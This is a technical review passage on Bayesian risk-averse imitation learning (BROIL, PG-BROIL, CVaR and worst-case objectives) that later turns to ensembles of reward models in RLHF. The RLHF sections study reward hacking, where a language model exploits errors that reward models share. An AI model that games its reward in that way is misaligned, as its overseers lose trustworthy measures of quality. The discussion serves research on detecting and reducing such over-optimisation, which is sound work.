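In this experiment, a factory owner decides each period whether to replace the parts of an ageing machine. The model has four states of wear, two actions and γ = 0.95. The cost of replacing parts is normally distributed. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the cost follows a gamma distribution whose tail becomes heavier as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so the 2,000 reward samples come directly from these distributions. The linear programme has 8 occupancy frequencies and 2,000 slack variables.

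At λ = 1, the optimal policy never replaces the parts, since doing nothing is cheaper on average. As λ falls, the policy becomes more likely to replace them. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states of wear and always in the fourth. Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little mean return improved CVaR a lot. They used α = 0.99, so the tail consisted of only 20 samples.

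### The ambiguous demonstration

The other experiment uses the grid of white and red cells described earlier, where the policy with the best CVaR of the margin avoids the red cells. As λ rises, the margin policy tends more towards the shortcut, and at λ = 1 it goes through the red cells.

The return policy at λ = 0 differed from the demonstration in one state. A reviewer of the paper attributed this to a tie between two actions, but Brown and colleagues attribute it to their setting the rationality parameter β to 10, which meant the posterior allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a much higher β, the policy copies every demonstrated action.

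They compared BROIL with two older methods that use the demonstrator's feature counts. Maximum-entropy IRL matches those counts on average while keeping behaviour otherwise as random as possible, and it doesn't account for risk. Its policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning) maximises the margin over the demonstrator under the worst-case reward function. Its policy avoided red cells but was highly random and didn't always reach the exit quickly.

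BROIL beat both methods on mean and CVaR, but Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the reward posterior rather than on a true reward function. BROIL optimises this same score, so for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, no other policy can improve on its mean or CVaR over the same samples without doing worse on the other. The comparison therefore shows how much worse the older methods score because they optimise other objectives, but not that BROIL would serve the demonstrator better. One reviewer praised scoring on the posterior because it avoids favouring a method by picking a convenient true reward. A test that draws many true rewards and generates demonstrations for each would also avoid this, and it would measure performance on a reward function that the learner doesn't have.

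The comparison also puts LPAL at a disadvantage. The original LPAL requires the designer to specify which features are good and which are bad. Brown and colleagues removed this requirement, since BROIL doesn't have it, and allowed weights of either sign. The worst-case margin is then the negative of the feature-count bound on regret, so it is at most 0 and reaches 0 only if the policy matches the demonstrator's feature counts. Any deviation counts as a loss, even if the policy spends less time on white cells because it reaches the exit sooner. If a designer knew that both colours were bad and specified this, the original LPAL would not penalise a quicker exit.

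### Run times

Brown and colleagues solved the linear programme for a 60 × 60 grid with 3,600 states in an average of 119 seconds, using a standard solver on a laptop. They contrast this with the two hours that another CVaR method needed for a grid of similar size. That method solves a different problem, the risk from random transitions under a known reward, so the comparison is weak evidence of either algorithm's quality.

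They also ran scaling tests on the machine-replacement problem, increasing the number of states with 200 reward samples and the number of samples with 100 states. Neither test covers problems with many states and many samples. The 119 seconds also exclude the time to draw the reward samples, which can be much longer when the sampler has to plan for every proposal.

### The reviewers' objections

All four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues agreed that it should be accepted. Their most common complaint was that the experiments were too small. One pointed out that larger tests would not have required Bayesian IRL, because the researchers could have written down a distribution over rewards by hand, as they did for the machine. The published paper refers to its run-time tests, which show that the programme can be solved for thousands of states but do not show that the resulting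 policies are good.

Another reviewer objected that the number of variables becomes huge in large state spaces. The linear programme also requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Brown and colleagues left this problem to future work, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear programme with gradient-based training.

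Two reviewers asked what happens if the prior is wrong. The published paper refers to statistical methods that make Bayesian analysis less sensitive to the prior, but tests none of them. It also acknowledges that BROIL does not guarantee safety. A reviewer also asked about errors in the MCMC samples. On this, the paper says that replacing a distribution with samples is a standard optimisation technique with known properties. Those properties cover chance variation between sets of samples, but not a sampler that has failed to converge.

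One reviewer was not convinced that CVaR is the best way to adjust caution. Brown and colleagues note that the approach also works with other convex risk measures, for which the linear programme becomes a still-tractable convex problem. The method therefore depends less on the choice of measure, but it remains unclear which measure best reflects what an owner cares about.

### The case for worst-case methods

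Worst-case (or maxmin) methods choose the policy with the highest minimum performance over all admissible reward functions. Their main advantage is that they require no probabilities. BROIL at α = 0.95 gives little weight to a disastrous reward function with a posterior probability of only 0.1%, but that probability may be wrong by a factor of a hundred if the prior or the demonstrator model is poor. A worst-case method protects against this reward function however improbable it seems.

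A worst-case method has the disadvantage of protecting against reward functions that the demonstrations contradict as much as against those they support. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Such caution also makes the policy less useful, and the people affected may not consider it safe.

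The worst-case result depends heavily on where the designer sets the limits of the admissible set. In the machine-replacement problem, costs have no upper limit, so every policy has an infinitely bad worst case. Chen and Bowling conclude that a worst-case analysis makes no sense for such distributions. Restricting the analysis to the sampled reward functions gives a finite answer, but that answer gets worse as more functions are sampled, whereas the CVaR of the samples converges to a fixed value.

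Worst-case methods are therefore most convincing if the designer can name a small, bounded set of reward functions and has no reliable way to assign probabilities to them. The choice is also less stark than it looks. Lobo and colleagues prove that the blend of mean and CVaR is itself a worst case, in which an adversary may change the probabilities of the samples within certain limits. Their proof does not depend on what the samples represent, so it applies to reward samples too. With λ as the weight on the mean (they use it for the weight on CVaR), the adversary must leave each sample at least λ times its original probability and may raise it to at most

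(1 − λα)/(1 − α)

times that probability. At λ = 0 and α = 0.95, for example, the adversary can make any reward sample up to 20 times as likely. BROIL thus gives some protection against a posterior with wrong probabilities, but the adversary cannot add a reward function that is missing from the samples.

### Choosing α and λ

The same result makes it easier to choose α and λ. The adversary does the most damage by raising the probabilities of the worst 1 − α share of samples as far as possible and lowering all the others. A sample in the tail then counts

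1 + (1 − λ)/(λ(1 − α))

times as much as a sample outside it.

| | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 11 |
| α = 0.95 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 21 |
| α = 0.99 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 101 |

λ = 0.5 may sound like an even compromise, but at α = 0.99 it makes a sample in the tail count 101 times as much as any other. In the two-plan example, the threshold of λ ≈ 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of about 2. An owner should therefore choose the pure shortcut only if the worst sample deserves at most about twice the weight of each of the others.

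The stakes determine which ratio is reasonable. Brown and colleagues compare a car that detects an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the robot loses little by being wrong, so it can use a λ near 1.

α determines which outcomes count as bad, and the number of samples limits how high it can be. The tail contains N(1 − α) samples, which is 100 for N = 2,000 and α = 0.95. In their pest-control simulation, Lobo and colleagues had only 100 samples and chose α = 0.7, which put 30 in the tail.

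An objective for tail performance doesn't need a sharp cutoff between the tail and the other cases. Chen and Bowling propose "k-of-N" objectives, which draw N versions of a problem and score the policy on one chosen at random from its k worst. They compared 1-of-5 with 10-of-50 in a simulated diabetes treatment with uncertain rewards and transitions. Both objectives concentrate on the worst fifth of cases, but 10-of-50 has a much sharper cutoff. On more than 10,000 newly drawn versions, the 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth but gave up more performance in the favourable cases.

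An engineer can also solve the programme for a range of λ values and show the owner the resulting policies. There may be only a few distinct policies, because a linear programme's solution tends to stay the same over an interval of λ and then jump. The two-plan example has only two solutions, apart from ties at the threshold.

Setting a limit on risk gives finer control. In their portfolio problem, Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise the CVaR of the loss while requiring a minimum mean return. The reverse, maximising the mean while requiring a minimum CVaR, adds one linear constraint to the programme. If the robot's owner accepts a CVaR no worse than the detour's −10, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 4/9, which gives a mean of 6.04 instead of the detour's 5.2. A minimum CVaR is also easier to discuss with an owner than a value of λ, if the rewards have meaningful units.

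### Why the optimised CVaR is too optimistic

Picking the policy with the best bound on one set of samples makes that bound too optimistic. Similarly, the policy the programme finds by optimising CVaR usually has a better CVaR on the samples than under the full posterior.

Suppose each of 40 plans earns −100 under 5% of the posterior and 10 under the rest, and the plans' bad cases are independent of each other. The true CVaR of every plan at α = 0.95 is −100. With 59 independent samples, the chance that a given plan earns 10 on all of them is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. But the chance that at least one of the 40 plans does so is 86%. The optimiser will then choose such a plan and report a CVaR of 10.

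Rockafellar and Uryasev measured the error in a portfolio of three investments for which they could calculate the best CVaR exactly. At a risk level of 0.99, they optimised the portfolio ten times, with sample sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 and two ways of generating the samples. The reported CVaR of the loss was optimistically low in nine of the ten cases. With 1,000 samples it was 5% too low by one method and 8% by the other, and with 20,000 all errors were below 1%. The error may be larger for a policy for 3,600 states with four actions, because optimisation can fit its 14,400 occupancy frequencies to chance features of the sample more closely than it can fit a portfolio of three investments.

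A choice of λ based on the training samples may also fail to generalise. Lobo and colleagues trained treatment policies in a cancer simulation on 100 samples of uncertain patient responses and tested them on 50 others. On the training samples, more weight on CVaR improved the tail and more weight on the mean improved the average, as expected. This pattern did not quite hold on the test samples. A plot of mean against CVaR on the training samples can therefore show a trade-off that doesn't hold on new samples.

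This bias would disappear if the policy were optimised using the exact posterior instead of a finite set of samples. Lobo and colleagues prove that, in that case, a policy optimised for the mean earns its predicted return on average over repeated trials. If the objective also gives some weight to CVaR, the true return is on average at least as high as the value of the blended objective. These results require the prior and the model of the data to be correct.

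The remedy is again to draw a fresh set of reward samples for the finished policy, preferably from separate MCMC chains. An engineer who also used the first set to choose λ should settle on λ before drawing the second. Chen and Bowling reduce the problem during optimisation by drawing new samples at every step, so the policy cannot adapt to a fixed set. Fresh samples correct only the error from finite sampling, not errors in the posterior itself.

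## Risk-averse training without a model of the environment

In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues introduce PG-BROIL, an algorithm that keeps the blend of mean and CVaR but trains the policy on its own experience. Unlike the linear programme, it does not require a finite list of states or known transition probabilities. It needs only sampled reward functions and an environment, usually a simulator, in which to run the policy.

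### The policy gradient

A policy gradient method describes the policy by adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, and changes them in small steps that raise the return. It can estimate the direction of each step from trajectories alone. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the parameters, so the transition probabilities drop out of the derivative of the logarithm. For a single reward function R, the gradient is

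∇ρ(π, R) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) × A_R(s_t, a_t) ]

where the advantage A_R(s, a) is how much better action a is, under R, than the policy's average choice in state s. Each step makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

PG-BROIL repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Score these same trajectories under each of the N reward samples. The average score under sample i is vᵢ, an estimate of the policy's return.
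3. Find the σ that maximises σ − Σᵢ (σ − vᵢ)₊ / (N(1 − α)). As a function of σ, this expression consists of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ, so it is enough to try each vᵢ.
4. Add up the gradients for all the reward samples, each multiplied by a weight cᵢ, and change the parameters in that direction.

The weight is

cᵢ = (1/N) × ( λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) × 1[vᵢ ≤ σ] )

where 1[…] is an indicator, equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Every sample gets a share of the weight λ, and the samples under which the policy currently does worst get extra weight. At λ = 1 the method reduces to ordinary training on the mean reward function.

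Extra reward samples require no extra trajectories. An engineer can combine the advantages under all the samples into a weighted sum for each action, Σᵢ cᵢAᵢ, and pass it to a standard algorithm. Javed and colleagues mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy.

In the two-plan example, suppose the robot takes the shortcut half the time. Its return is −12 under sample 1, 5 under samples 2–4, 0 under sample 5 and 8 under the other 15. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, sample 1 has a weight of 0.525 and every other sample 0.025. The gradient with respect to the probability of the shortcut is 0.5 × 1.9 − 0.5 × 36 = −17.05, so the next step makes the shortcut less likely.

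The indicator can give the wrong slope at the edge of the tail. In this example, every σ from −12 to 0 gives the same maximum. If the program picks 0, the condition vᵢ ≤ σ also includes sample 5, and the slope of CVaR comes out as −16 instead of −36. A similar error occurs when the tail is smaller than one sample. One of PG-BROIL's tests had seven equally likely reward functions and α = 0.95, so the formula gives the worst one 2.9 times the weight it has in CVaR. The policy is then more cautious than intended for the chosen λ. To avoid both errors, one can sort the returns and give the extra weight to exactly the worst 1 − α share, counting only part of the sample at the edge where necessary.

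### Tests with a known distribution over rewards

Javed and colleagues first tested the training method on reward distributions written by hand, so that errors in an inferred posterior wouldn't affect the results. In one test, a simulated robot moves to a goal and can cut through a grey region. Each step in this region changes the reward by −500 or −40 with 5% probability each, by 0 with 20%, by +40 with 30% and by +50 with 40%. The average change is +5, so a risk-neutral robot should go through the region.

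With a high λ, the robot went through the region. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values it took a longer path almost entirely outside it. In a second test, with a cart balancing a pole, lowering λ also reduced average return and improved CVaR. In a third, a robot arm entered a risky area less often.

At λ = 0, however, the policy for the grey region had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. Since λ = 0 optimises CVaR alone, no other policy should have a higher CVaR. Training had therefore failed to find the optimum.

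### TrashBot, Reacher and Boxing

In the remaining experiments, the reward samples came from Bayesian REX, which infers feature weights from ranked recordings. Unlike the earlier BROIL experiments, these measured whether the policy did the intended task.

TrashBot must pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. The reward has three features, one for each area and one for picking up trash. One of the researchers steered the robot to produce three pairs of trajectories and ranked each pair. Being in the white area correlates with the preferred behaviour but is not the goal of the task, so a learner can easily learn to reward it.

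In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a target. The agent saw five ranked pairs in which the arm never entered a marked region of unknown value. During training and testing, the target moved around, and the region sometimes lay in the way.

The comparison included behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions; GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations; and RAIL, a version of GAIL that optimises CVaR over trajectories. Of the last two alternatives, one trains on the most likely reward function and the other on the mean reward function.

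| Method | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The TrashBot figures are averages over 10 random seeds, with 100 test episodes of 100 steps. The Reacher figures come from only 3 seeds, with 100 episodes of 200 steps.

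In TrashBot, the mean reward function gave being in the white area about the same weight as picking up trash, so a robot trained on it had little reason to collect any. Many of the individual reward samples, however, gave the white area a negative weight. A robot that only stays there does badly under those samples. PG-BROIL emphasises the worst of them, so the robot has to collect trash to compensate.

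PG-BROIL's advantage in trash collected is large compared with the spread between runs, but its advantage in avoiding the grey area is less certain. In a second table in the paper, for the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area. With 82 times as much training, GAIL spent only 0.35 steps there, though it still collected only 3.3 pieces.

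Reacher shows the value of caution when the environment changes. The demonstrations contained no information about the unknown region, so its weight varied from −1 to +1 across the reward samples. The mean and the most likely reward functions both gave it a positive weight, and the arms trained on them often entered it. With a symmetric prior, the mean weight under an exact posterior would have been zero, so the positive value was probably an accident of sampling. PG-BROIL avoided the region because some samples penalised it. It spent 102.0 steps at the target, against 94.5 for the mean reward, but this difference is small given standard deviations of 60 to 70 steps.

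The third task was the Atari game Boxing, with three preferences over mediocre play. The features recorded whether the agent hit its opponent, got hit or stayed away. Training on the mean or the most likely reward function produced agents that stayed close to the opponent even when it hit them. PG-BROIL scored 23.9, meaning that its agent landed about 24 more hits than it received, while the other five methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. This experiment also used 3 seeds.

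### The best λ differs by task

Javed and colleagues report results for the λ that worked best in TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3). For Reacher, they report λ = 0.15 without explaining the choice. The formula from the previous section converts each λ into the weight of a reward sample in the tail relative to one outside it.

| Task | α | λ | Relative weight of a tail sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 0.95 | 0.8 | 6 |
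| Boxing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Reacher | 0.9 | 0.15 | 58 |

The amount of caution therefore differed almost tenfold between tasks, and the demonstrations don't indicate which value to use. Picking the best λ requires measuring performance on the true task, which someone who learns a reward from demonstrations cannot do directly. A user who has to guess λ may therefore do worse than these results, which show what PG-BROIL can achieve with a good value. As with the linear programme, the owner can instead choose among policies trained for several values. The risk level α is easier to set, because λ had little or no effect in these experiments when α was 0.8 or below.

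### Why training is unstable near λ = 0

The two-plan example shows one cause. CVaR is highest when the robot takes the shortcut with probability 2/7. The slope of CVaR is +20 below this probability, where sample 5 is the worst, and −36 above it, where sample 1 is the worst. The gradient does not shrink near the optimum, so steps of a fixed size keep overshooting it. The drop in slope is 56(1 − λ), which is largest at λ = 0.

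Noise makes this worse. With 100 trajectories, the observed share of shortcuts typically differs from the true probability of 2/7 by about 0.045. An error of this size shifts the estimated return by 1.6 under sample 1 and by 0.9 in the opposite direction under sample 5. The two true returns are equal at this point, so which sample counts as the worst depends on chance.

Javed and colleagues suspect the indicator, which switches a sample's extra weight fully on or off. They therefore tried a smooth alternative, the entropic risk measure

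−(1/κ) log E[ exp(−κX) ]

whose gradient weights each reward sample in proportion to exp(−κvᵢ). The results were similar. In TrashBot the best λ was 0.7 instead of 0.8, and in the grey-region task the robot crossed the edge of the region at low λ. Smoothness may have made little difference because the weights can still be very unequal. At κ = 1, the value for TrashBot, a sample with a return 5 points lower gets 148 times the weight.

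The small number of reward samples is another likely cause. Javed and colleagues ran 20,000 MCMC steps but kept only 20 samples, so the tail contains one sample at α = 0.95 and two at α = 0.9. At λ = 0 and α = 0.95, a single reward function determines each update, and another MCMC run might have supplied a very different one. Using more samples would take little extra computation. With linear rewards, the advantage is a weighted sum of the advantages for the individual features, so TrashBot needs only three feature advantages whether there are 20 reward samples or 2,000.

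### Newer work on CVaR gradients

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, analyse how the number of posterior samples affects such a gradient. In their setting the transition probabilities are uncertain, but the gradient has the same form, an average over the worst samples multiplied by 1/(1 − α). They prove that its expected squared error is at most a constant divided by the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. The constant depends on how much the weighted gradients vary. For CVaR, the average squared weight is 1/(1 − α), which is 20 at α = 0.95, compared with 1 for the mean, so estimating the CVaR gradient to the same precision takes far more samples.

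They also prove that after T updates the expected size of the gradient is of order 1/√T + 1/√r, so more updates cannot compensate for too few samples. With a fixed set of data, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, and which may not be the best policy.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small gridworld, with 50 independent data sets. With five observed transitions, a policy based on the single best-fitting model had an average loss of 37.1. Optimising the mean over the posterior reduced this to 33.9, so most of the gain came from using a posterior instead of a single model. Optimising CVaR at 0.9 instead of the mean gave a loss of 32.9, close to the 32.5 of the best policy for the true model. With 50 transitions, the average losses of the mean and CVaR policies differed by only 0.04.

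Caution should fade as data accumulate, and Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how quickly it does. In their model, CVaR underestimates the true value by an amount proportional to

φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / ((1 − α)√n)

where n is the number of observations and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Four times as much data halves the underestimate. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by about half. The model differs from BROIL in one important respect, because it applies CVaR afresh at every time step, as if the unknown parameters were drawn again each time. This allows step-by-step planning, whereas BROIL assumes that one unknown reward function applies throughout.

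Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, study the CVaR of the total regret an agent accumulates while learning, under the least favourable prior. They bound this from above using an algorithm that uses no prior, because the best Bayesian learner must do at least as well as that algorithm under any prior.

A larger body of work optimises CVaR over trajectories, where the reward function is known and the risk comes from chance. The usual gradient keeps only the worst trajectories. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) write that this wastes most of the data, prevents the policy from learning from its successes, and makes the gradient vanish if all the worst trajectories are equally bad. They add a second estimate of the same objective, based on quantiles, that uses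 every trajectory. In a maze where a short route crosses a cell with a very variable reward, training with the usual gradient failed to produce a reasonable policy, while their method settled on the safe route. The results are averaged over 10 seeds.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep all the trajectories but cap high returns. They prove that maximising the average capped return gives the CVaR-optimal policy if the cap equals that policy's VaR. Since this VaR is unknown, they gradually move the cap towards the current policy's VaR. In Luo and Delage's tests, return capping earned high returns but did not always find the risk-averse route.

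PG-BROIL has only part of the problem that these remedies solve. It learns from every trajectory, since it scores all of them under the reward samples in the tail. It doesn't use the extra information in the other reward samples, and capping returns would not change that, because a reward sample whose return is above the cap contributes no gradient. One older remedy, starting with risk-neutral training and gradually increasing caution, does carry over, but Mead and colleagues warn that the policy can then get stuck near the risk-neutral solution.

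### Combining reward models for language models

RLHF trains a language model to produce responses that a learned reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If training continues for too long, the scores keep rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Using several reward models can reduce over-optimisation if their scores differ on the responses that exploit one of them.

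Coste and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three from the pessimistic counterpart of the formula described earlier,

−τ log E[ exp(−r/τ) ]

where the expectation is over the reward models' scores r for one response. This is the entropic risk measure again. It equals the average score after an adversary has made low scores more likely, where a small τ lets the adversary change the probabilities more. As τ grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as τ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. If the scores have a Gaussian distribution, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

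To illustrate the differences, consider an invented example in which ten reward models each score three responses. Response A gets 2 from eight models and −3 from the other two, response B gets 0.5 from all ten, and response C gets 0 from eight and 5 from the other two.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | −3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mean minus variance/2τ, τ = 1 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
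| Entropic formula, τ = 1 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst half of the models | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

B ranks highest under all the cautious rules. The variance penalty treats A and C alike, although the two dissenting models score A lower than the others do and C higher. The penalty can also be too large. At τ = 0.25 it gives A a score of −7.9, below the lowest score from any model, while the entropic formula gives −2.6. The minimum uses only one model's score, and CVaR lies between the minimum and the mean.

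*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* still recommends the variance penalty for small sets of models, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five models and Gaussian scores, the estimate's typical error is 71%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 200 models.

Other methods change the training rather than the score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) restricts changes to the language model more tightly for responses whose reward is more uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the minimum rule to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The probabilities a trained model assigns to responses imply a reward, and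 the method uses the lowest reward implied by any model in an ensemble.

### Caution about each response or about the whole policy

BROIL first averages reward over everything the policy does, separately for each reward function, and then selects the reward functions with the lowest averages. The rules for combining reward models reverse this order, taking the worst scores for each response and then averaging over responses. A different model can therefore supply the minimum for each response, even though only one reward function can be true.

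The second order is never less pessimistic than the first. In the two-plan example, CVaR at 0.95 is −30 for the shortcut and −10 for the detour. If CVaR is applied to each plan separately, a mixture that takes the shortcut with probability 2/7 scores −15.7, the weighted average of the two. BROIL gives the same mixture −4.29, because the plans fail under different reward functions. A policy trained on separate scores therefore gains nothing by hedging between the plans, and it would always choose the detour. The practical advantage of scoring responses separately is that it produces one cautious reward per response, which existing training programs can use without further changes.

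Some work on language models uses CVaR for a different kind of risk. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) optimises CVaR over the rewards that one existing reward model assigns to the language model's outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of objective, which focuses on the worst share of responses. This helps against occasional bad responses, such as rare toxic ones, but not against errors in the reward model, because a response whose reward is mistakenly high will not be counted among the worst.

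### What experiments show about over-optimisation

According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, which contains no experiments of its own, Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions for both choosing the best of several responses and training with PPO. But they also found that all the models in an ensemble can fail in the same way, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Ensembles were more useful when their members already differed before learning from preferences than when they differed only in that last stage.

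Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why similar models help so little. Suppose each of J models makes an error that consists of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of each other. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement between the models = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding models reduces only the part of the error specific to each model. Disagreement between models also depends only on that part, so it cannot be used to detect the error they share. For example, if all the models overrate long responses by the same amount, that error causes no disagreement.

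If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, J models are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab audited real reward models from several families and found that four were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, the correlation was about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be worth only 1.8.

Analysis of the scores alone provably cannot detect an error that all the models share. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality and the model's error, so adding any amount to the assumed quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as a known correct answer.

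In a second test, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The answers came from a small language model that rarely solved the problems.

| Rule | Share of problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Variance penalty | 10.8% |

The mean and the two cautious rules differ by one problem, 12 correct choices against 13, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Averaged over the possible choices of models, five models did 2.8 percentage points better than one and overrated the chosen answers less. But on 32 of the 120 problems, choosing by the mean of the five models gave a wrong answer although a correct one was available.

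This test covered only selection, on one kind of problem with one weak language model. Training can search for errors much more thoroughly than a choice among 32 answers can, so shared errors may matter more in training. Afrin and Shihab also trained language models in a pilot with three seeds, which was too small to show a benefit or rule one out.

Open-ended writing is harder to study because there is no answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside models as stand-ins for true quality, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Whether an ensemble appears to reduce over-optimisation can therefore depend on which model a researcher uses to judge quality.

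### Posterior samples and their substitutes

Of the methods in this section, only PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX uses MCMC to draw reward functions from a posterior. This posterior is over the feature weights only, with the features held fixed, and the draws are samples from it only if the chain has converged.

Laplace methods begin with an ordinary trained reward model and place a Gaussian distribution around its weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where the data determine the weights well and wide elsewhere. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes a version for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the network stays fixed. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), reward models of this kind reduced over-optimisation when a language model chose the best of several responses. *Efficient Reinforcement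 Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Gaussian only to the last layer, about 512 weights in a language model, and uses the uncertainty to decide which comparisons to show people. Such a Gaussian is easy to sample from, but it covers only the region around one solution.

Variational methods choose a convenient family of distributions, fit the member that best approximates the posterior, and draw samples from it. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does this for the reward weights of a language model, to measure how many different rewards fit its behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same approach to make the reward model harder to exploit.

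An ensemble only resembles a set of posterior samples. Its members are separate training runs that may differ in random starting point, data or pretraining, and a kind of reward function may not appear among them in proportion to its posterior probability. Ensembles are also small. If five reward models were independent posterior samples, the lowest of their five values for a policy's return would bound the VaR at 0.95 with only 23% confidence, since 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

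Exact posterior sampling would not remove shared errors either, because all of PG-BROIL's reward samples use the same features and the same preferences. If a feature the owner cares about is missing, a policy can score similarly well under every sample even though the owner would reject it.

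## How errors in the approximate posterior change the guarantee

An engineer who samples rewards from an ensemble or a fitted Gaussian instead of the posterior can still sort the returns to compute a bound, but the bound then applies to the approximation. Let P be the exact posterior and Q the distribution that supplies the reward samples. If the prior and demonstrator model behind P are correct, and there are enough samples to give the VaR and CVaR of Q exactly, any remaining error in the bound comes from the difference between Q and P.

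### Total variation and the VaR bound

The total variation distance ε between P and Q is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A of reward functions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Let b be the VaR of a policy's return under Q at risk level α, and let A be the set of reward functions under which the policy earns at least b. By the definition of VaR, Q(A) ≥ α, so

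P(A) ≥ Q(A) − ε ≥ α − ε

The same proof works for an upper bound on regret if A is the set of reward functions under which the regret is at most b. For example, if ε = 0.02, a bound computed at 0.95 holds with posterior probability at least 0.93. An engineer who knew ε could restore the 0.95 guarantee by computing the bound at 0.97.

Because ε limits the error for every set of reward functions, the guarantee also applies to a policy optimised on samples from Q. The guarantee is usually pessimistic for a policy fixed in advance, because only the distribution of that policy's return matters. If the policy never encounters a feature, P and Q can disagree completely about that feature without affecting the policy's bound.

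### CVaR under the same error

CVaR depends on how bad the tail is as well as how likely it is, so the same ε can do more damage. Suppose every possible return lies between L and H. CVaR is the maximum over σ of σ − E[(σ − X)₊]/(1 − α), and the best σ lies between L and H. For any such σ, the shortfall (σ − X)₊ is between 0 and H − L, so its expected values under P and Q differ by at most (H − L)ε. The whole expression therefore changes by at most (H − L)ε/(1 − α) for every σ, and so does its maximum:

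|CVaR under P − CVaR under Q| ≤ (H − L) × ε / (1 − α)

*A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) gives this bound under a weaker condition, in which ε only has to limit the difference in the probability of a return below x, for every threshold x.

At α = 0.95, the inequality multiplies ε by 20. If ε = 0.05, the error can be as large as the full range H − L, so the CVaR bound guarantees nothing, although the VaR bound still holds with at least 90% probability.

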